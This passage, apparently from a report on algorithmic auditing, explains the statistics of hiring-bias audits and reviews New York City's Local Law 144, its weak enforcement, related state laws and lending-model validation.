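American employers have long compared this number with 0.8. Under the four-fifths rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), federal agencies generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. A higher ratio, such as 0.85, could still be evidence of adverse impact if the gap was significant both statistically and in practice.

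The federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) voted 2–1 on 8 December 2026 to rescind the four-fifths rule, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* (2026). Employers remain liable for disparate impact under Title VII, the federal job discrimination law. Auditors can still use 0.8 as a criterion, but anyone drafting an audit rule should state the number in the rule rather than refer to the federal guidelines. New York City's rules already require auditors to report impact ratios, and they treat scoring tools differently, as the section on hiring tools explains.

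### How much the records can prove

In an invented example, a screener selects 200 of 1,000 applicants in group A and 24 of 160 in group B. The rates are 20 percent and 15 percent, so the impact ratio is 0.15 / 0.20 = 0.75, which is below 0.8. If the screener had selected two more people from group B, the ratio would have been 0.81.

A confidence interval shows how much chance could have affected the result. Ratios are easier to handle as logarithms, and the standard error of the logarithm here is:

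√[(1 − 0.20) / 200 + (1 − 0.15) / 24] ≈ 0.199

Multiplying the standard error of the log ratio by 1.96, the usual figure for 95 percent confidence, gives 0.389, and e^0.389 is about 1.48. Dividing 0.75 by 1.48 gives the lower end of the interval, 0.51, and multiplying them gives the upper end, 1.11. The data are compatible with a screener that selects group B at about half the rate of group A and with one that slightly favours group B. If the screener treated the groups equally, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in seven.

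If the records are complete, we know that group B's selection rate among the 160 people was three quarters of group A's. The interval describes uncertainty about the screener's underlying tendency, and so about what to expect for the next applicants.

More data would settle the matter, as the table shows for the same two selection rates.

| Group A selected | Group B selected | Approximate 95% interval | What the data rule out |
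|---|---|---|---|
| 200 of 1,000 | 24 of 160 | 0.51 to 1.11 | Neither equal rates nor a ratio of 0.8 |
| 400 of 2,000 | 48 of 320 | 0.57 to 0.99 | Equal rates, but only just |
| 2,000 of 10,000 | 240 of 1,600 | 0.66 to 0.85 | Equal rates |
| 10,000 of 50,000 | 1,200 of 8,000 | 0.71 to 0.79 | Equal rates and a ratio of 0.8 |

Doubling the sample is enough to show that the groups' rates probably differ, but showing that the true ratio is below 0.8 requires about 36 times the original sample. The extra applicants also have to come from group B, because its 24 selections account for about 90 percent of the uncertainty in the original example. With 10,000 applicants in group A and still only 160 in group B, the interval would be 0.52 to 1.09, hardly narrower than before.

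A large employer can have the opposite problem. If its screener selected 20 percent of 50,000 applicants in group A and 17 percent of 8,000 in group B, the ratio would be 0.85, with an interval of about 0.81 to 0.89. The screener would pass the 0.8 test, but the gap would almost certainly be real. At group A's rate, the screener would have selected 240 more people from group B.

How to treat an inconclusive result depends on who has the burden of proof. Cen and Alur compare an audit to a statistical hypothesis test, in which a presumption stands unless the evidence against it is strong enough. If the law presumes that a screener is fair, the screener with 24 selections passes, because the data can't rule out equal rates. If the employer must show that the ratio is at least 0.8, the same screener fails, because the data can't rule out 0.51. The second rule would be hard on small employers.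 Even if both groups had selection rates of 20 percent, an employer with the same mix of applicants would need about 360 applicants in group B for the lower end of the interval to exceed 0.8.

Cen and Alur note that New York's rules require enough historical data for a "statistically significant" audit but don't define the term. Auditors could therefore reach different conclusions from the same data. A clearer requirement would state the presumption, the confidence level and what happens if the sample is too small. It should also account for repeated comparisons. If a screener is fair, an auditor who makes 20 independent comparisons at the 5 percent level still has a 64 percent chance of at least one false alarm.

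### When applicants' race or sex is missing

To compare groups of applicants, auditors need to know who belongs to each group, but many applicants leave questions about their race or sex blank. According to Cen and Alur, New York City's rules forbid auditors to infer the missing answers, so anyone whose race or sex is unknown is left out of that comparison.

Dropping applicants who left their group blank is safe only if they resemble those who answered. Suppose the invented employer had another 140 applicants of unknown group, 28 of whom the screener selected. If all 140 belonged to group A, the impact ratio would still be 0.75. If they all belonged to group B, it would be 0.87. In the worst case for group B, the 28 selected applicants belonged to group A and the 112 rejected ones to group B, and the ratio would be 0.40. That split is unlikely, but the range shows how much the result depends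 on an assumption about 11 percent of applicants. An auditor should report how many applicants left the answer blank and the selection rate among those applicants.

Where the law allows, an auditor could estimate race from surnames and neighbourhoods, but errors in the estimates tend to make a gap between groups look smaller. Suppose groups A and B have 1,000 applicants each and true selection rates of 20 and 15 percent, and the method puts one person in five in the wrong group, whether or not that person was selected. The apparent rates become 19 and 16 percent, and the ratio rises from 0.75 to 0.84, so the screener would pass because of the errors. An auditor who uses estimates should test them on applicants who did state their race, and report the error rate.

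Asking applicants directly is better, provided recruiters can't see the answers. The EEOC ended another source of demographic data on 8 December 2026, when it voted to stop requiring large companies to report their workers' race and sex each year. NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026) reports that the chair, Andrea Lucas, believes the reports encouraged employers to discriminate against people not considered minorities. The reports covered employees, not applicants, so an auditor couldn't have calculated selection rates from them, but investigators used them to decide which employers to look at. Lucas's concern is about managers using the data in their decisions, which an employer can prevent by storing applicants' answers separately and releasing them only to the auditor.

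### Testing matched applications

Past records can reveal a gap in outcomes between groups, but not whether the screener caused it by reacting to race or sex. Paired testing addresses that question. The auditor sends the system two applications that differ in one trait, such as whether the first name is typically male or female, and compares the results. Gao, Jiang and Yan used this method with invented job applicants.

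Pairing also makes the comparison more precise, because differences in experience or education cancel out. Suppose an auditor submits 1,000 pairs. In 930 of them both applications get the same result, in 45 only the man passes, and in 25 only the woman does. Men pass 2 percentage points more often, with a margin of error of about 1.6 points at 95 percent confidence, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. If the auditor had instead compared 1,000 unrelated men with 1,000 unrelated women, and about 30 percent of each had passed, the margin would have been about 4 points, and chance could easily have explained the same gap.

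A paired test misses discrimination that results from a feature other than the one the test changes. For example, a screener might deduct points for a career break. Both résumés in each pair list the same break, so the test finds no difference, even though the rule would reject more women if more of them had taken breaks. The employer's records would show the lower pass rate among women but not its cause. To find the cause, an auditor can use the records to identify a suspect feature and then run new pairs that differ only in that feature.

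The test applications must resemble real ones, and the screener must receive them with its usual documents, because adding a careers page was enough to produce racial gaps in Karvonen and Marks's experiments. A paired test sent straight to the software does not measure how recruiters treat applicants.

*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) adapts the idea to real applicants. The method changes each person's protected traits, and features closely linked to them, to the values typical of the favoured group, then scores the person again. If the decision flips, a human reviews it. The method was tested on public census data, with an income above $50,000 standing in for success in hiring. Reviewing the 5 percent of cases with the largest changes found 55 percent of the people the method counted as harmed, compared with 6 percent when cases were picked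 by group membership.

Those figures are less impressive than they look, because Barach defines a harmed person as someone whose rejection flips in this same re-scoring. The test shows that the method can rank its own findings well, but not that it catches discrimination through features the auditor forgot to list. Correcting the flagged decisions also closed only part of the gap, because supposedly neutral features still correlated with the protected traits. Listing those features would be even harder with a screener that reads whole résumés.

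### Accuracy and calibration

A screener that picked applicants by lottery would have an impact ratio close to 1 in any large sample, but it would be useless for identifying good workers. Showing that scores predict good work therefore requires separate evidence. The employer can compare scores with the later performance of the people it hired, but it never learns how rejected applicants would have done. One remedy is to interview a small random sample of applicants from below the cut-off and treat them like the other interviewees.

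A score is calibrated across groups if it means the same thing in each, so that male and female applicants who score 80 turn out equally well. A calibrated score can still be wrong more often about one group, as happened in the dispute over COMPAS, a tool used in American courts to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Vadlamani and colleagues recount that the news organisation ProPublica found the tool wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk more often, and that the developer replied that its scores were calibrated.

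Both can be right if reoffending rates differ between the groups. Suppose that in both groups, 70 percent of people labelled high-risk reoffend and 30 percent of those labelled low-risk do, so the labels are perfectly calibrated. In the first group, half of 1,000 people are labelled high-risk. Of the 500 who don't reoffend, 150, or 30 percent, had that label. In the second group, a quarter of 1,000 people are labelled high-risk. Of the 600 who don't reoffend, 75, or 12.5 percent, had that label. People who don't reoffend are therefore more than twice as likely to be labelled high-risk if they are in the first group.

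The two sides are measuring different things, so more data would not resolve this conflict. The criteria have to specify which measure to use. The usual complaint about a screener is wrongful rejection, so an auditor would compare how often it rejects qualified people in each group.

### What people do with the score

An audit of the software alone can miss unequal treatment elsewhere in the hiring process. Suppose a screener passes 400 of 1,000 applicants in group A and 64 of 160 in group B, which is 40 percent of each. Recruiters then interview 200 of the 400 and 24 of the 64, so 20 percent of all group A applicants get an interview, compared with 15 percent of group B. The impact ratio is 1.00 for the screener but 0.75 for the whole process. Recruiters can also offset a gap that the software creates, and an audit of interviews alone would then miss the software's fault.

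Cen and Alur observe that New York City's rules don't specify whether the audit covers the tool, the whole decision process or some part of it. An auditor should calculate the ratio at each stage. The auditor can also use the logs to check how often recruiters opened applications below the cut-off, how long they spent on them, and whether they overrode the score more often for one group.

Vadlamani and colleagues consider this kind of audit particularly hard because there are no good benchmarks for how people should use a system's advice. But an employer can learn a lot without such benchmarks by hiding the score for a random tenth of applications and comparing recruiters' choices with and without it. If recruiters interview far fewer low-scoring applicants when they can see the score, the screener is influencing their decisions.

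### Confirming that the audited version is the one in use

A company could give the auditor a better version of its screener than the one it uses on applicants. Volkswagen did something similar with diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and lowered emissions during them. The two versions could also differ unintentionally, for example if the vendor updates the prompt during the audit.

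The auditor can record the parts that the vendor and employer control (the prompt, parser, cut-off and settings) at the start and compare them with the live system at the end. To check them all together, the auditor can run a replay test, which sends a few hundred applications from the company's logs through the live system again and compares the new scores with the old ones. The auditor should first run some applications twice to learn how much the scores normally vary.

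Abraham and Bucknall found that the identity of the rented model is harder to confirm, so researchers have tried to identify models from the text they produce. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) tests whether answers from a service differ from those of a trusted copy of the model by more than chance would allow. In the summer of 2024, answers from 11 of 31 services offering Meta's Llama models differed from those of the version Meta had released. Each check cost less than a dollar. Without a trusted copy, as with most commercial models, an auditor can compare a service's current answers with its earlier ones. This can reveal a change, but not whether the service ran the promised model to begin with.

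A difference doesn't prove that the provider cheated, because honest companies also change settings that affect a model's wording. A provider might also send only some requests to a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (2026), by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, aims to distinguish this partial substitution from honest changes in settings. It measures how surprising each answer would be from the advertised model, adjusts for shifts that affect all answers alike, and counts the answers that still look unusual. In tests on 26 services that appeared honest, it raised false alarms at most 6.9 percent of the time. When a tenth of the answers came from another model, the median detection rate across 16 combinations was 99 percent with 200 requests.

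*API-TAIL* was worse at detecting an older release of the same model, which is a likely substitute if a provider is slow to update. In one setting, it detected none of the cases with a tenth of answers replaced and only 7 percent of those with a quarter replaced. It also needs the advertised model's weights, so it works only for models that the auditor can download. A clean result therefore offers reassurance that the provider hasn't switched entirely to an unrelated model, but much less reassurance that it hasn't made a small update.

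The test requests should look like ordinary use. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) uses such prompts so that a dishonest provider can't detect the audit and send those requests to the genuine model. For the screener, the simplest approach is to mix the test résumés with the day's real applications. The employer must agree to this, and there must be a way to remove the test résumés before a recruiter invites a fictitious applicant to interview.

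### Writing the result

Casper and colleagues conclude that readers can't interpret an audit without knowing the auditor's access and methods. An audit report should therefore list what the auditor asked for but did not get, and any records it left out and why. For instance, an auditor who lacked the recruiters' logs can't vouch for the interviews.

For the invented screener, a sound finding would be that the observed impact ratio was 0.75, below the limit of 0.8, and that the true ratio plausibly lies between 0.51 and 1.11. Reporting only that the screener failed would overstate the evidence, and reporting that the gap was "not statistically significant" would suggest that the auditor had found equal treatment. The auditor should also report how many group B applicants a clearer answer would require. At these selection rates, detecting a difference between the groups would take about 300,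 and showing that the ratio is below 0.8 would take about 5,800. An employer with 160 such applicants a year would need about two years to reach 300 and more than 36 to reach 5,800, so showing that the ratio is below 0.8 would require records that the vendor pools across its customers.

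## Auditing hiring tools

In July 2023, New York City became the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024). The requirement, Local Law 144, is the main test so far of mandatory outside audits. Researchers have collected and checked more than a hundred of the resulting audits, and in 2025 state auditors reported on how well the city enforces the law.

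### What New York City requires

New York City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021) applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen job applicants or employees seeking promotion. It places no duties on the tool's vendor. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the law covers an employer's job if the work is done at least partly at an office in the city, or is fully remote but associated with one. Software that searches a résumé bank for people to invite to apply is exempt, because those people have not yet applied.

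If the invented warehouse company used its screener to fill jobs at a New York office, it would need an independent audit of the screener from within the past year and would have to publish a summary of the results on its website. At least ten business days before using the screener, it would also have to tell applicants who live in the city that it uses one and which characteristics the screener assesses. The notice must explain how to request a different selection process, but under DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) the company does not have to offer one.

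Under the same rule, the auditor of a tool that selects people calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. With two sexes and seven racial or ethnic categories, there are up to 23 impact ratios. The employer publishes them along with the number of applicants in each group, the number whose group is unknown, the source of the data, and the dates of the audit and of the tool's first use.

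An auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), both employees of the audit firm Eticas, object in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* that this excludes Native American and Pacific Islander applicants, whose groups each make up well under 1 percent of the city's population. The employer must still publish an excluded group's numbers and selection rate, so readers can work out the ratio themselves, though it may not tell them much when the group is small. In one of DCWP's worked examples, the only ratio below 0.8 is for Native American women. The tool selected 7 of the 17, and selecting one more would have raised the ratio from 0.79 to 0.90.

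Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. In another of DCWP's examples, a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" has an impact ratio of 0.33 for Asian women. An employer could publish that result and keep using the tool without breaking the law. The employer might be breaking other discrimination laws, but DCWP refers discrimination claims to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

The city also took its list of race and sex categories from the federal workforce report, which the EEOC voted in December 2026 to stop requiring. An employer might argue that the law no longer specifies any groups to compare. The city could remove the doubt by listing the groups in its own rule.

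### The yearly clock and the penalties

An employer must stop using a tool once its latest audit is more than a year old. A new audit can reuse old data, because the city does not specify what period the data must cover. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found 2024 reports that seemed to use data from the same period as the employer's 2023 report. Such an audit lets the employer keep using the tool for another year without examining how it treated anyone in the year since the previous audit.

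The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use is a separate violation, so using one unaudited tool for a year could cost roughly $182,000 to $547,000 if the city charged for every day. Failing to notify an applicant is a further violation. These sums might worry a small employer, but an employer would pay them only if DCWP discovered the violation.

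### How an employer can decide that the law does not apply

The law covers a tool only if the employer uses it to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". DCWP's rule limits this phrase to three situations:

- the employer relies on the tool's output alone
- the output carries more weight than any other criterion
- the employer uses the output to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgement.

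The warehouse company's recruiters rarely open applications that score below 70. They reject the unopened ones on the score alone, so the law applies. But the company could adopt a written policy that weights the score at 40 percent, years of experience at 40 percent and the recruiter's impression at 20 percent. The score would no longer outweigh every other criterion, though it could still decide many applications. The company could then conclude that it needs no audit, and it would not have to send DCWP its reasoning.

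Wright and colleagues point out that two employers can use identical software and have different legal duties. Applicants can't tell which duties an employer has, because that depends on how its recruiters weigh the software's score internally. Employers also seem unsure. One published an audit with a long disclaimer arguing that its tool was not covered by the law.

An employer can also avoid the audit by not using such tools for jobs in New York. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had done this to comply. So the law can change how a company hires without producing an audit for researchers to find.

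### The trouble with counting scores above the median

For tools that score applicants, DCWP's rule replaces the selection rate with a "scoring rate", the share of a group that scores above the median of the whole sample. The impact ratio compares the groups' scoring rates. An auditor would probably treat the hypothetical screener as a scoring tool, because the employer sets the cut-off.

An audit can comply with the rule and still miss the almost complete exclusion of one group. In a hypothetical pool of 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B, 50 people in each group score above the median, so the published impact ratio is 1.0. But the employer has time for only 20 interviews and invites the 20 highest scorers, 18 from group A and 2 from group B. The selection rates are 18 and 2 percent, so the impact ratio at the real cut-off is 0.02 / 0.18, or 0.11.

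The same problem arises with less extreme data, such as two equally large groups whose scores follow bell curves of the same width, with averages a fifth of a standard deviation apart. With a cutoff at the median, the impact ratio is about 0.85. It falls to 0.76 if only the top 20 percent of applicants pass, and to 0.66 if only the top 5 percent pass. An employer that rejects only the bottom tenth would have a ratio of about 0.96, so the median would instead make its hiring look less equal than it is.

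Gerchick and colleagues call the median unrealistic for this reason and recommend reporting disparities at every point in the score range. An auditor can do this with the same data, since the city's calculations are only a minimum. For an individual employer, the most useful additional figure is the selection rate at the cut-off it used during the audited period.

### Whose applicants the auditor counts

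The rule normally requires an audit to use historical data, meaning records from actual use of the tool. These records can come from several employers, even if they hired for different kinds of jobs. An employer may rely on an audit based on pooled records if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool.

Pooling data across employers gives small employers a large enough sample, but it can also hide one employer's bad result. Suppose 100 employers each receive applications from 100 men and 100 women. At 99 of them, 40 men and 40 women pass. At the remaining employer, 40 men and 20 women pass, for an impact ratio of 0.5. The pooled ratio is 0.995, and all 100 employers can publish it. A better rule would require each employer to publish the pooled result and its own result side by side, with a warning about uncertainty if it has few applicants.

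If there are too few historical records for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may use test data. DCWP requires an explanation of where the test data came from, but has no rules for how to create them. Gerchick and colleagues found one audit whose applicant scores came from a random number generator, and another whose test data gave every group the same selection rate. Neither dataset could show how the tool treats people. Such cases were fairly rare, since 75 percent of the reports they collected used historical data, 16 percent used test data, and the rest didn't make the source clear.

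The auditor also depends on the audited company for records. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino suggest that regulators fully re-examine a small random share of audited systems, running each system to verify the data. Eticas sells audit software and could benefit from more demanding rules, but the proposal addresses a real gap, because the city's required calculations would not reveal that a company had withheld records from an unfavourable month.

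### What low publication can and cannot prove

Wright and colleagues made the best-known attempt to measure how many employers comply. From 24 October to 9 November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for work, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers then checked the students' findings and asked employers to correct mistakes.

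| Employers | Number | Published an audit | Posted a notice to applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

If students found no audit for an employer, the employer may be ignoring the law. It may also not use a covered tool, may have sent its notices by email, or may have posted the report where students couldn't find it. These figures therefore don't show that 95 percent of employers broke the law. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance". They can count employers that comply but not those that don't, because nobody outside the companies knows how many are covered.

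The compliance rate depends on how many of the 267 employers with city jobs used a covered tool, which is unknown. The 14 audits would represent about half of the employers that needed one if a tenth used such a tool, but only about 9 percent if six in ten did. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them, which the researchers could not verify.

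The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants. The search took place within four months of the start of enforcement, when some employers may still have been looking for an auditor.

Publication remained rare over the following year. Gerchick and colleagues searched for more than a year and found audits for only about 2 percent of the Fortune 500. They contrast this with an industry estimate that more than 98 percent of those companies use software to manage applications. That comparison doesn't show whether the companies complied either, since much of this software may not score or select anyone, and some of the companies may not hire in New York.

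It is clear from the low numbers that the law rarely gives applicants anything to read. The law relies on informed applicants to pressure employers, but trained students who looked for little else usually found nothing, even after clicking through an average of 17 to 19 pages. None of the 13 distinct reports they found explained its results well enough to help someone decide whether to apply.

### What the published audits contain

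Gerchick and colleagues tried to collect every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports by 31 organisations. An audit in their count covers one tool for one type of position, so a single report can contain several. Three audit firms produced more than half of the reports.

Many reports omitted basic facts. In 86 percent of the audits, the researchers could not find the date the employer began using the tool, which the law requires. In 62 percent, they could not tell which jobs the tool screened for. They found 2024 updates to only 13 of the 25 employer reports from 2023, though some employers may have stopped using the tool. Employers often posted the new report at the same web address, which erased the previous year's results.

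The audits' calculations were also unreliable. DCWP's rule divides each group's rate by that of the group with the highest rate, so an impact ratio can't exceed 1. Yet 54 percent of the audits contained a ratio above 1, usually because the auditor had divided by a different group's rate. The choice of comparison group matters most when the group with the highest rate is small. Leaving that group out of the comparison can raise every other group's ratio.

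Wright and colleagues counted individual ratios and found that only 9 of 386 fell below 0.8, the traditional warning level in American discrimination law. Gerchick and colleagues counted audits and found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53 percent of them. Much of the difference comes from this choice of what to count. If 9 in 386 were the usual rate, and each audit contained 23 independent ratios, about four audits in ten would include at least one low ratio. All the low ratios in the larger study came from comparisons by race or by race and sex combined, and none from comparisons by sex alone.

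The results are less certain than either count suggests because some applicants did not give their race or sex. This happened in 83 percent of the audits, and in several, these applicants far outnumbered the rest. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how low each group's ratio could be if all the unknown applicants belonged to that group and the tool had rejected them all. Under this extreme assumption, 70 percent of the ratios could be below 0.8. If the unknown applicants had the same demographic mix as the others, 28 percent still could be. These percentages measure how many apparently good results depend on what happened to people the auditor left out, not how many tools discriminate.

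Companies still advertised their audit results. One vendor claimed that its audit had ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", but did not publish the number of applicants in each group. One auditor passed its clients even when most applicants' race or sex was unknown, and the researchers found no published audit in which it had failed a client.

### What auditors said in interviews

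Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners, including auditors, about how the law worked in practice. According to a companion study by Wright and colleagues, auditors said that many, and perhaps most, tools on the market fell below the 0.8 level. Several said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it.

If these accounts are right, the published audits are skewed towards favourable results. Wright and colleagues found one case that fits, an employer that had removed a report with two ratios below 0.8 from its website before their study began. The employer did not answer their questions, and it may have removed the report only because it had stopped using the tool in New York.

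A lawyer could have good reason to advise a client not to publish its audit results. The city doesn't punish a low ratio, but a rejected applicant could use it as evidence in a discrimination case, which might cost far more than the city's fines. The law therefore makes publishing riskiest for employers with the worst results. The interviews can't establish how often lawyers give this advice, because 16 people are too few for an estimate and auditors have a commercial interest in stricter enforcement. Still, the auditors had seen unpublished results that the researchers who searched websites had not.

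Auditors also told Groves and colleagues that they struggled to get the data they needed. Local Law 144 gives auditors no right of access, so an auditor who is refused data can only report on what the client or vendor supplied, or turn down the job.

### The State Comptroller's review

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, examined DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective".

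DCWP reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. When state auditors reviewed the same companies, they found at least 17 potential violations involving audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and how employers posted the results, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells audits under the law and produced a fifth of the reports in Gerchick and colleagues' collection.

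The comparison is good evidence that the city's reviews were superficial, because both teams looked at the same companies. The 17 violations were only potential, and one company could account for several, so the comparison does not show that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law. It also does not measure compliance across the city. The companies came from lists of employers with published audits, compiled by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, so none of them could have ignored the law entirely.

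DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find such employers, and it received very few. The Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, and 75 percent of them never reached DCWP. One caller was told to complain to the employer. Even with a working hotline, complaints would be a poor way to enforce this law, because an applicant who received no notice probably doesn't know that software was involved.

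In June 2025, DCWP's commissioner told the city council that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the work (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). The city's technology office could have supplied some of the missing expertise, but the Comptroller found that DCWP had not consulted it when judging possible violations.

Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives DCWP no power to investigate proactively, while the Comptroller concluded that proactive enforcement is allowed. The text of the law supports the Comptroller at least in part, because it lets the city's lawyers bring any appropriate action to correct a violation without requiring a complaint.

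### The city's response and enforcement in 2026

DCWP answered that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had relied on complaints because its resources were limited. Timko and Schmidt report that DCWP accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route and track complaints properly, consult the technology office, monitor whether employers renew their audits, and ask for demonstrations of tools where appropriate.

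DCWP declined the recommendations that would have dealt with employers it doesn't currently detect. It would not study why so few people complain, set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or commit to investigating all the potential violations that state auditors had identified. Its promised reforms could therefore improve the audits of employers that already publish them without affecting employers that don't.

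Samuel Levine, who had run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the agency's commissioner in early 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research division, and advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported in October that Levine's AI strategy emphasised enforcing existing laws. These are signs of greater capacity and determination, but they do not show that the city has penalised an employer for using an unaudited hiring tool.

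The audit requirement appears unchanged. In late August 2026, DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, the city's official page on the law, still linked to the original law and the 2023 rule and mentioned no amendment. New York City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect employees. A drafter copying New York's law should therefore assume that it still contains the median calculation and the narrow definition.

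### What outside tests of language models add

Researchers can test a language model on invented résumés without an employer's permission. Local Law 144 doesn't require paired tests like those by Gao and colleagues and by Karvonen and Marks, described earlier, but auditors can add one. An employer with an unexplained low impact ratio would have good reason to pay for it.

The impact ratio implied by a gap in a paired test depends on how selective the employer is. Gao and colleagues found a 2.12-point gap in favour of White names in GPT-3.5-turbo. If an employer using that model interviewed 50 percent of White applicants, the ratio for Black applicants would be about 0.96. If it interviewed 10 percent, the ratio would be about 0.79. A small bias in the model can therefore have a large effect when an employer has many applicants for each job, assuming the gap stays the same size as the employer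 becomes more selective.

Those experiments showed that a model can favour either White or Black candidates. The low ratios in the published audits had no single pattern either. Gerchick and colleagues found that 41 percent of the result sets with a low ratio included a non-White group selected at less than four-fifths of the White rate, while the rest were more mixed.

Outsiders usually don't have the vendor's prompt, parser or cut-off, so their experiments can't show that a particular employer discriminates. Auditors can best use these experiments to decide which changes to try on the real system.

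### Mobley v. Workday

A lawsuit in California may put pressure on vendors, which New York's law does not regulate. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in 2023. He said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform and been rejected every time, and that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

Workday argued that the employers made the hiring decisions. In July 2024, federal judge Rita Lin let Mobley pursue the claim that Workday was legally an agent of those employers, because they had allegedly handed the job of rejecting candidates to its software. In May 2025, she gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates.

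The case does not create a duty to audit, but if vendors can be liable as agents, they have a reason to test their products across all their customers, which no single employer can do. Litigation can also force a company to hand over internal records that an auditor under Local Law 144 has no right to see.

The lawsuit also shows a gap in the city's audit. Local Law 144 requires comparisons only by sex and race, not by age or disability. An employer could therefore publish perfect ratios even if its software rejected nearly everyone over 40.

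### Illinois, California and Connecticut

Other states have passed rules on hiring software without copying New York's audit. Illinois amended its Human Rights Act, effective 1 January 2026. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) explains that an employer now violates civil rights law if its use of AI in employment decisions has a discriminatory effect, even an unintended one. Employers also may not use zip codes as a stand-in for race or another protected trait, and must give notice that they use AI. The state has postponed the rules on the timing and content of the notice. A separate Illinois act requires an annual audit of frontier developers, but that audit does not cover hiring.

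California's civil rights regulations on automated decisions took effect on 1 October 2025. They apply the state's existing discrimination law to hiring software and require employers to keep the related data for four years. An employer accused of discrimination can cite its bias testing in its defense, and the court can consider how good the testing was. The state's privacy regulations also require notices and a self-assessment, as described earlier.

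Connecticut's law, Senate Bill 5, is partly based on New York's but requires disclosure instead of an audit. From 1 October 2027, employers must tell applicants the name and purpose of the tool, the personal data it uses, and where the data come from. An earlier version would also have required employers to give the main reasons for a rejection.

| Place | Main duties on employers | Outside audit required? |
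|---|---|---|
| New York City | Yearly audit, published summary and notice | Yes, if the employer's use of the tool meets the city's definition |
| Illinois | No discriminatory effect; notice | No |
| California | Compliance with discrimination law; four years of records; privacy notices and self-assessment | No |
| Connecticut, from October 2027 | Notice about the tool and its data | No |

Illinois prohibits unequal results but doesn't require anyone to calculate selection rates, so the warehouse company could break the law for years without knowing it if nobody compared the pass rates of men and women. New York requires the calculation but allows any result. Employers in California and Connecticut have a better reason to test, because a court may consider their testing when somebody sues. But an employer that tests and then ignores a bad result may be worse off than if it hadn't tested,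 since the applicant's lawyers can ask for the records.

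## Auditing lending models

A bank's credit model usually goes through more checks than hiring software. Employees other than its developers test it, government examiners can inspect their work, and compliance staff look for illegal discrimination. None of these checks produces a published report by an outside auditor. In 2026, federal agencies relaxed their guidance on testing models and stopped enforcing one of the main rules against discrimination in lending.

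### How a bank checks its own model

A hypothetical bank uses a scorecard, a formula that turns an applicant's income, debts and repayment history into a score, and lends to anyone who scores at least 620. Before launch, employees who did not build the scorecard validate it, following steps like those in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. They examine its design, assumptions and data, and compare its predictions with what borrowers did. If it predicted that 4 percent of borrowers with scores near 620 would default and 7 percent did, the bank might recalibrate it. After launch, the employees monitor it as the economy and the mix of applicants change.

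The guidance calls good validation "effective challenge". Validators need the expertise to criticise the model, enough independence to be objective and enough influence to get it changed. The bank's internal auditors then check whether the validation was rigorous, generally without repeating it.

Unlike most auditors of hiring tools, validators can see the code and years of repayment records, and they usually finish before the model affects anyone. But validation is a first-party audit, because the bank is examining itself, and rejected applicants never see the results.

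Validation also has a different purpose from a fairness audit. The guidance defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, such as losses on bad loans. A scorecard could predict defaults accurately, pass validation and still reject one racial group far more often than another. A separate fair-lending analysis checks for that gap.

Examiners are the closest thing to third-party auditors in this system because they are independent of the bank. They can review both validation and fair-lending tests, but their findings generally stay confidential.

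### What changed in April 2026

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. The Federal Reserve's version is letter SR 26-2, and the OCC's is Bulletin 2026-13. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies expect the new guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may also matter to smaller banks that rely heavily on complex models.

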